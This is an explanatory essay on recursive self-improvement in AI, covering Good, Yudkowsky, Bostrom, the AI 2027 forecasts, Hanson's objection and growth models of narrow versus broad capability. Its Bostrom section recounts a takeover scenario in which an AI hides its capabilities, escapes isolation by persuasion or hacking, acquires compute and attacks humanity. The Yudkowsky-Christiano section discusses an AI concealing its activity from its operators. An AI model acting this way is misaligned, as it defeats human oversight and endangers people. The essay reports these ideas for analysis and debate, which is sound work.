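# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the point at which it reaches institutions, the economy and the physical world

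## What recursive self-improvement is, and what it means for it to reach the outside world

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. For decades it was a thought experiment, because no program could do any useful part of AI research. Language models now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, and several of those companies plan to hand over more of the work. One question is how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, if at all. Another is when this process starts to depend on, or change, the firms, governments, power grids and factories outside the laboratory.

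### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's definition

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

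The definition implies that the machine could produce the first improved design, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at design, but it doesn't determine how quickly further improvements would follow. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the sequence could go on indefinitely without becoming an explosion. Much of the later literature is about whether the first improved design would lead to an explosion.

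Good had written a rougher version of this argument a few years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote more about the world outside the laboratory. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine, after which science would advance faster than ever before. People would need the machines' political and economic advice, because the machines would also cause overpopulation as disease disappeared and unemployment as robots they designed took over work. Good wanted a single such machine under United Nations control, and wrongly guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

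Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did much to spread the term "recursive self-improvement". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise his definition in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*: the system must expand its capacity to improve, not just perform better on tasks. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient machine instructions, can produce a faster copy of itself by processing its own source code. But the copy can't make further improvements, because it applies the same optimisations as the original.

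Zhang and colleagues sort systems into three levels, a scale they credit to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code, as some computer viruses do, without necessarily working better. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement increases a system's ability to improve itself. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached this level.

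That judgement is about programs that modify themselves, for instance by rewriting their own prompts, memory or surrounding code. It is less conclusive about a company whose staff use one model to help make the next. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase is supposed to be. If the self is the whole laboratory, including its staff and chips, Yudkowsky's test becomes whether the new model contributes more to its successor than the old model contributed to the new one. A laboratory could pass this test even if none of its models ever edited itself.

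### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. To make one, a company gathers and filters a very large body of text, code and images. In pretraining, a neural network running on many thousands of specialised chips learns to predict the next piece of that material. In post-training, the network learns from narrower material, made up of examples of good answers and tasks whose results a program can check. The checkable tasks use reinforcement learning, which makes the steps behind a correct attempt more likely next time.

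The final training run uses only a small share of the computing power, or compute, that goes into developing an AI model. Researchers first try out ideas in many smaller runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final runs and 90% for experiments. It cites another estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model. The paper divides compute into three uses: training compute builds the model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that now do research. The other inputs are human staff and data.

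The experiments mostly produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure these by algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 because of better algorithms.

AI now does part of nearly all this work, though its share varies by task. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). An engineer can give Claude a loosely stated problem and let it choose the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified. In the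 first half of 2026, people still made most of the decisions about which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. By September, Anthropic counted Claude as leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision.

The unevenness comes partly from training. As Salvaggio points out, reinforcement learning with automatic checks improves skills that can be checked automatically, and code is the obvious example, since a computer can run it to test whether it works. No such check exists for whether a research question is a good choice, or at least no quick one.

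### Four things that share a name

Authors disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Associated Press reporters found that some companies count any feedback from AI into model development, while others count only AI that develops models entirely on its own (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since programmers use the last generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and states that it does not have one. A laboratory could therefore fit Thickstun's description without meeting Anthropic's definition.

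Cunningham and colleagues get round this by defining four separate things:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Almost any technology qualifies. Steel goes into the machines that make steel.
- Automatability of research and development means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. This concerns ability only. A laboratory might keep its human researchers anyway, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.
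- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute.
- An intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that can design machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that even full automation may not bring acceleration if ideas get harder to find or some scarce input holds up the rest. Full automation may also be unnecessary, because AI could speed up research enough for a self-sustaining acceleration while people still did some of the steps.

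### A simple growth equation

The difference between these cases comes down to one number. Let $A$ stand for algorithmic efficiency, and hold staff and chips fixed. A bare-bones equation for the loop is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{r}$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which $A$ rises. The exponent $r$ is an elasticity, the approximate percentage change in that speed when $A$ rises by 1%. If $r$ is 0.5, the speed rises by about 0.5%. If $A$ starts at 1, the solution is $A = (1 + (1-r)t)^{1/(1-r)}$, except at $r = 1$, where it is the exponential $e^{t}$.

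| $r$ | $A$ at time 0 | $A$ at time 1 | $A$ at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | infinite |

When $r$ is 0.5, improvement continues, but the percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by time 2. When $r$ is 1, the growth rate stays constant. When $r$ is 1.5, the growth rate doubles by time 1, and $A$ reaches 16 at time 1.5 and 400 at time 1.9.

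This is a model, not a forecast. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the bottom row only means the equation must stop holding before time 2. A unit of time could be a month or a decade. The value of $r$ can also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it cannot improve dominate the total cost and the acceleration fades. In their account, $r$ is the sum of two effects: how much past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and how much better algorithms make AI researchers more capable. Whether the sum exceeds 1 on fixed hardware is disputed.

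The equation also shows that the cases would be hard to tell apart early on. At $r = 1.1$, $A$ is 2.87 at time 1 and 9.31 at time 2, compared with 2.72 and 7.39 for plain exponential growth. But the $r = 1.1$ curve goes to infinity at time 10, while the exponential stays finite at all times.

Improvement can also accelerate without an explosion. If the speed of improvement equals $A$ times its natural logarithm, and $A$ starts above 1, the growth rate rises forever. This meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, but $A$ is finite at every date.

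According to a forum summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and progress at a human pace would be extremely unlikely. The equation supports only part of this. Steady exponential growth requires $r$ to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence, but growth does not flatline when $r$ is below 1. With $r$ at 0.5, $A$ still reaches 36 by time 10.

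A later treatment, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is more patient with the middle. Its starting point is the first nuclear reactor, where the key quantity was $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. (This is a different number from $r$. A reactor with $k$ above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to $r = 1$.) Yudkowsky sets out three cases for the returns on reinvested intelligence:

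- In the "fizzle", each further gain costs exponentially more computing, and even an artificial John von Neumann turns out not to be worth the expense.
- In the "combustion", AI systems join a world economy that already does most of the work of improving them, and growth speeds up gradually.
- In the "explosion", one system reinvests its gains on a short timescale, through better software or access to more existing machines, with no need to build chip factories first.

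The last two cases differ in speed and in where the improvement happens. Combustion involves the whole economy throughout, whereas in the explosion the wider world matters only after one system has become very capable.

### Coupling with the outside world

Coupling is the stage at which the improvement process depends on, or changes, organisations, markets or physical production outside the research itself. The process needs chips, electricity, money, data, and permission to build and operate. It changes the world through products, through decisions that people hand over to AI or base on its advice, and eventually through physical production.

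Even a self-sustaining acceleration needs inputs from outside the laboratory. The definition excludes growth in those inputs, but the laboratory must still keep its existing chips, power them and have the legal right to use them.

Coupling can be institutional, economic or physical. Local opposition to data centres is an institutional example. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition in America led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Compute is an input to the loop, so these cancellations can slow AI research.

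In the economic example, a company sells a better model, buys more chips with the revenue and trains the next model on them. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is already clear within a single firm, even if the economy barely changes. They add that investors currently provide most of the labs' funding, so expectations of future revenue drive the loop more than revenue does.

Physical coupling appears when the laboratory has a good design for a larger model but must wait for someone to build a chip plant or extend the power grid. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and bandwidth between chips among the things that might replace intelligence as the limit on AI progress.

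Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the varied work that produces economic output. The self-improvement loop can accelerate if only narrow capability feeds back into it, so a laboratory's algorithms could improve at a rising pace while hospitals, building firms and ministries were little affected. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, with the gains in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, though they allow that narrow progress could spill over into other work.

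AI can also affect the outside world without any further self-improvement. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stopped improving today, and gives computer security as an early example. Its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks. The hard part then became patching them fast enough, which is work for the many organisations that run the software.

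Self-improvement is already coupled to the outside world in a weak sense, since revenue buys chips and models find flaws in other people's systems. Writers on the subject don't agree on when this coupling becomes the main factor, and they fall into roughly four camps. Some expect self-improvement to go very far inside one laboratory, on the chips it already has, before the outside world matters much. Others think AI can acquire general ability only by working in the real world, so the loop has to leave the laboratory to continue. A third, more economic camp treats markets, chip plants and robots as parts of the loop, with economic output and AI ability each raising the other. A fourth expects organisations and laws to set the pace, because firms and governments adopt new tools far more slowly than laboratories produce them.

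## The view that self-improvement could go far inside one lab first

Writers who expect self-improvement to go far inside one laboratory argue that software research needs little from outside. A better training method runs on the same chips as the old one. Because an AI researcher is a program, a laboratory that has a good one can run as many copies as its chips will hold, working around the clock and thinking faster than people do. The laboratory can also keep their discoveries secret. If good ideas don't become too hard to find and experiments don't run short of computing power, the AI's abilities could grow enormously while outsiders see only ordinary product releases.

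### Why a machine would improve its software first

Yudkowsky made the fullest early case for this view in 2013. He treats a self-improving system as an investor that puts its effort wherever returns are highest per unit of time. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the investor can reinvest every gain immediately, the hourly investment returns far more, because 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. Rewriting code resembles the hourly investment, and building a chip factory resembles the yearly one. So the system should rewrite its code while that works, rent or buy existing machines when it can, and leave factories until last.

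This order of events doesn't show that the gains from code are large, so Yudkowsky turns to human evolution for evidence. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by blind trial and error, and he sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. Natural selection also couldn't use a cleverer ancestor to design the next one, whereas a machine can immediately use each gain to improve itself further. He therefore expects a self-improving system without outside help either to stall or to improve explosively.

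Fossils aren't direct evidence about AI programs, though, and Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty of improving an AI almost certainly follows a different curve from the difficulty of evolving a brain. He expects engineers to have an easier time because they can reach designs that natural selection can't. Progress at today's laboratories doesn't settle the question. It is steady but partial, which he thought would be rare, but the AI systems there get a great deal of outside help from staff and new chips.

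He also thinks the process could start well short of the ultraintelligent machine that Good imagined. He guesses that the starting point is far above an improved optimising compiler but well below a fast AI equivalent of John von Neumann working in parallel copies. Such a system might be very good at computer science and still bad at persuading people, so a company could cross the threshold with a model that seemed unremarkable at the tasks its customers cared about.

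### Bostrom's four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into a sequence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts with a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being improved. At first nearly all the effort comes from people. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own contribution overtakes theirs, and from then on every improvement also increases the effort available for the next. His scenario for a system that seizes power has four phases:

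1. Before criticality, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence. Human programmers still do most of the work.
2. Recursive self-improvement begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Its ability soars, and skill at AI research lets it acquire other skills it lacks, such as hacking, strategy or persuasion.
3. During covert preparation, the system settles on a long-term plan and hides how capable it has become. If its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it talks someone into connecting it or hacks its way out. It may then earn money, legally or otherwise, and buy more computing power.
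4. Overt implementation begins once the system is strong enough to stop hiding. It might open with an attack on humanity. If people pose no threat to it, they might die anyway, as enormous construction projects destroy their habitat.

In this sequence, the system makes contact with the outside world late. During the second phase, it goes from less capable than its programmers to far more capable than anyone, all on the laboratory's own machines. In the third phase it rents servers or pays people outside the laboratory, but nobody recognises what it is doing. People notice only the fourth phase, which arrives abruptly because the system has already built up so much ability. The system chooses when that phase begins, though an owner who kept control of it could choose instead. Bostrom thinks that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably hold a decisive advantage over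 everyone else, although the system might also turn against the project.

In this account, an AI seems to need surprisingly little human help to start acting on the physical world. Bostrom borrows a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs DNA strings whose proteins do particular jobs, emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks one person to mix the vials the laboratories send back. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom warns readers not to focus on the details, and offers such stories only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

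A reader can accept the second phase and still doubt the fourth, because great intelligence may not bring great power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes this objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse.

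### Why the economy might show nothing

In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed how this would look from outside. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this because he thought a slightly worse AI should come before an incredibly capable one and should already transform the world. Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ends.

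Yudkowsky's reasons are mostly about thresholds outside the AI. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. A few hours of further training might be enough to produce one that could hide everything, and that AI would act. He also sees thresholds in how the operators behave, and imagines a laboratory that sees startling results, debates whether to tell an outsider, and decides against it.

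Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation keeps weaker AI systems from having much effect. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he argues, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects AI to have almost no effect on the economy until a system can get round the bureaucracy altogether. He concludes that AI's effects will be sudden, though others cite the same slowness of institutions as a reason to expect them to be gradual.

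One of his examples cuts both ways. In 2013 he had treated predicting the shapes of proteins as a sign that an AI was close to building molecular machines. By 2021, as Yudkowsky himself wrote, the program AlphaFold 2 was good enough at this to start replacing other methods, and it had barely affected the wider world. That fits his claim that technical precursors can have little impact. It also means that an ability he had placed near the end of an explosion turned up in a specialised program with no explosion at all. (The DNA scenario does ask for more than prediction, since the AI must design new proteins that work together.)

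The argument from concealment also depends on the premise that the AI wants something its makers would forbid, which Bostrom defends in a separate chapter. Without that premise, how late the AI reaches the outside world depends on its owner, and an owner who needs revenue, or at least investors, to pay for chips has a financial reason to reveal it. A company might still hold back its best model while selling a weaker one, as in more recent versions of the argument.

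### The software intelligence explosion and *AI 2027*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems would do the work of human researchers, designing and running experiments to make a better successor, but in far greater numbers. This modern form of the argument no longer requires a program that rewrites its own source code.

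The best-known scenario built on this idea is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company automates its research with unreleased models, each of which helps to make the next. The public uses weaker models and learns late how far the company has got. The outside world then changes very quickly. In the ending where the developers succeed in aligning the AI with the goals they intended, people begin to colonise space around 2030.

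The *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to AI 2027, defines an intelligence explosion as a vast improvement in AI capabilities over months or years that comes mainly from using computing power more efficiently. It breaks the process into milestones. A superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole research job, and a superintelligent AI researcher comes after that. The forecasters say they had to rely on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

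*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, explains that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The group kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

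### The forecasts of November 2026

The group has revised its dates several times since. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their dates only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

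The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Roughly, a company would rather have such a system and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. Before the revision, Kokotajlo had expected this soonest, giving a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

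Those figures imply a short gap between an AI that beats top experts at AI research and one that beats them at everything. The second can hardly arrive before the first, so in a large share of the futures the group considers, it follows within months. The lab-first view depends on the gap being short, and anyone who thinks AI needs long practice in the real world will reject that claim.

The group relies mainly on an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because staff are only one input to progress and extra effort from them produces a smaller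 overall gain. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had implied a chance below 4% of such a speed-up by November. They estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
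| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, which assumes a software-only explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

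The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further automation, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. The date gets later when the group also requires its runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them draw on the same few months at the same few companies. METR also gave a wide range, saying it would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI also accounted for 80% of the acceleration at the bottom of that range, its contribution would be about 1.2, the figure the group uses for May, and most of the reason for the sudden revision would disappear. At the top of the range, the forecasts would be too cautious.

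Sympathetic readers disagreed about how much of the view to accept. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting about themselves. According to the same post, Christiano, who argued for the gradual side in 2021, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. However, a fast takeoff would not necessarily stay inside a single laboratory.

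### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could make growth extremely fast but denies that one project would pull far ahead of the others. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper restates the puzzle behind Hanson's side. If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling further ahead. It doesn't, because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out.

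The same could hold for AI projects. If there are many of them, with designs similar enough that they can trade code and ideas, each project gets most of its improvements from the others, and a laboratory that discovers something useful earns more by selling it than by keeping it to itself. Yudkowsky compares this to Stephen King, who sells his novels to hundreds of thousands of readers and spends some of the money on other people's books. Projects that fall behind can catch up easily, so no lead lasts. Hanson forecast that world output in such an economy would double at intervals of between a month and a year. Growth would involve markets from the start, so there would be no long private phase hidden from the public.

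A toy model shows why trade could beat isolation. Let a system's ability be $\sqrt{HS}$, where $H$ is hardware, which it can buy, and $S$ is software, which it must write itself. Both start at 1. The system's effort per unit of time equals its ability, and each unit of effort adds one unit to either $H$ or $S$. A system that works only on software has ability $1 + t/2$ at time $t$. A system that spends half its effort earning money for hardware and half writing software has ability $e^{t/2}$. At time 10, the first system has ability 6 and the second has about 148.

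Two of the model's assumptions favor Hanson. The trader can buy hardware instantly at a fixed price, and software has steeply diminishing returns. If ability rose in proportion to software, the isolated system would grow exponentially too, and if returns to software were higher still, it could explode before the trader's first order of chips arrived. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson in effect assumes that returns to software are that high. He argues that with high enough returns, one project wins whatever the other conditions are. As an example, he imagines a trick that gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds, and says no runner-up would find it in the same five seconds.

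He adds that improvements don't always spread. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because genes did not pass between the two. In 2013 he saw AI projects as similarly cut off from one another, with designs so different that code from one was of little use in another. That description fits poorly today, since most frontier models are transformers, the same basic kind of neural network. Even then he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share source code, and he no longer found Hanson's picture "completely unthinkable".

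### What secrecy changes

Similar designs make copying possible, but a laboratory can still keep its methods secret. How much secrecy matters depends on the exponent $r$ in the growth equation $dA/dt = A^r$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. The table gives the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's for two laboratories on the same curve, 0.1 units of time apart, when neither can copy the other. If a unit is a year, the gap is about five weeks.

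| $r$ | Time 0.1 | Time 1 | Time 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.00 |

The follower never falls further behind in time, but the effect of its delay depends on $r$. When $r$ is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks even without copying, so its secrets matter little. When $r$ is 1.5, a five-week delay becomes a fourfold gap. Yudkowsky made this argument using a rival seven days behind, a delay that becomes a gap large enough for the leader to shut the rival down. Copying would have to work faster than the explosion to prevent this, so a leak that takes six months would greatly limit the leader's advantage in a three-year takeoff but barely affect it in an eight-week one.

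The incentive to keep secrets changes in the same way. King sells his novel because he would gain very little by keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky thinks the finder of a powerful discovery that can be quickly reinvested could gain more by keeping it secret and using the lead than any buyer could pay. So the faster a laboratory expects to improve, the less reason it has to trade, and Hanson's mechanism would weaken just when it mattered most. But if every laboratory keeps its discoveries secret, the leader also loses the ones its rivals would have published.

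A lab can keep secrets from the public more easily than from a determined rival. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would narrow the lead much as trade does in Hanson's account. But it wouldn't help hospitals, ministries or ordinary firms, which might know as little as they do in Bostrom's third phase. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that even an intelligence explosion spread over many AI systems could leave humanity out, because a newly discovered algorithm can't be copied into a human brain.

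## The view that general ability has to be learned in the real world

Lab-first forecasts assume a short gap between mastering AI research and mastering everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that the gap will be long. He doesn't dispute that AI could take over AI research. But he doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, with little contact with the rest of the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company, because they would have nothing to practise on.

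### Reed's argument

Reed thinks AI systems get good at whatever they have a chance to practise, and he sees little sign of a single general intelligence that grows with each model. That would explain why their abilities are so uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law. It would also explain why laboratories now add skills by buying reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, which builds them, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure in a frontier model. If this training taught skills that carried over widely, Reed would expect the companies to have shown it by now.

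Reed also claims that laboratories lack the data to train models in most kinds of work. Programming is the exception, because code is the work itself and a great deal of it is online. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary. He guesses that without the internet, bringing models to today's level of coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

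Reed argues that better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each example, wouldn't solve this. For most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist in any form a company could feed to a model, and even a very efficient method needs some examples to learn from. He also thinks the record of past progress is weaker than it looks. He cites two researchers, Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit most of the gains in ability per unit of computing to better data and less to better algorithms.

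That leaves simulation, and Reed has two objections to it. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix problems in real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, so a model can score higher without producing more usable fixes. For most jobs, an isolated laboratory would have only tests like this. Its models might look close to superintelligent on them and then fail outside the laboratory, which is the "Goodhart singularity" of his title.

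Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under realistic conditions a trained model always departs from its stated objective, however well people specify it, because some approximation, estimation and optimisation error remains. This is a reason to want outside checks, though the departure could be small.

The other objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and revealed by what they buy and sell. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the argument earlier. An AI planning a restaurant can simulate the kitchen and the staff rota, but whether people on a particular street will pay £18 for the lamb depends on what they do when they see the menu, which they may not know beforehand. No dataset contains the answer before the restaurant opens, so a better simulator can't supply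 it.

Hayek's point is narrower than Reed's conclusion. It applies to selling, negotiating, governing and other work that depends on what people turn out to want. It applies much less to machining a part or deciding whether a dot on a microscope slide is a cell, where the only difficulty is that the laboratory hasn't collected the examples.

Reed concludes that models will acquire most non-coding skills only as companies deploy them throughout the economy. He allows one alternative, in which a laboratory rebuilds parts of the economy for itself, for instance by opening factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but that would also take time and a lot of money. He admits that he would like this to be true, and tells readers to discount his conclusion accordingly.

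### Patel's and Bradley's versions

About a year earlier, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had described a related process in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his production work. They could improve within a session as he corrected them, but they lost what they had learned when it ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. The models lack continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it.

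If someone solves this, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of a model would take different jobs across the economy, learn them as people do, and pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job at once. He thinks this system could become superintelligent quite quickly, even with no further progress in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person by 2032. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that continual learning would arrive in stages and reach human level in perhaps 5 to 10 years.

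Patel's version could therefore be fast once it starts, but it is slow to begin because nobody yet has the learning method. Reed, by contrast, doubts whether an isolated laboratory could find such a method.

Reed quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating laboratories as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. He also credits Bradley with the idea that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes some of them over. Even a perfect record of how people work today would then go out of date, and a laboratory would have to keep deploying its models to find out what they needed to learn next. Similarly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that running a company well means having an edge over its rivals, which will have AI too.

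### Narrow and broad capability in a growth model

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility mathematically. In their diagram, better algorithms raise both narrow and broad capability, and economic output rises with broad capability, but only narrow capability feeds back into the search for better algorithms.

The condition for algorithms to accelerate is therefore the same as before, $r > 1$, except that $r$ now counts only the contribution of narrow capability. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

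$$r + s > 1$$

The pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The extra term $s$ is the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. If the pass-through is constant, $s$ is zero and the two kinds of capability accelerate together. If each further improvement in algorithms does less for broad capability than the last, $s$ is negative and can cancel the acceleration.

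As an example with made-up numbers, let $r$ be 1.2 and $s$ be −0.3, and suppose algorithms improve by 10% a month at first and the pass-through starts at 0.5.

| Month | Algorithmic efficiency | Its monthly growth rate | Pass-through | Monthly growth rate of broad capability | Broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 5.0% | 1 |
| 18 | 10 | 16% | 0.25 | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 100 | 25% | 0.13 | 3.2% | 3.5 |
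| 37 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.06 | 2.5% | 4.3 |

Algorithmic efficiency goes to infinity in month 50, which counts as an explosion, but broad capability never exceeds 5.3 times its starting level. Progress would therefore look very different in the laboratory's algorithms than in the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues find a negative $s$ plausible, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks and data may be scarce for other tasks. But their model does not require a negative $s$. A new learning method that made every job easier to learn would increase the pass-through, so Reed and his critics are in effect arguing about the sign and size of $s$.

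The diagram also captures only half of Reed's view. It allows algorithms to improve without much gain in general ability, but it does not allow work in the economy to create that ability. Another version of the model includes this feedback loop, in which greater capability raises output, output generates data, and data raises capability.

### Does skill at research carry over?

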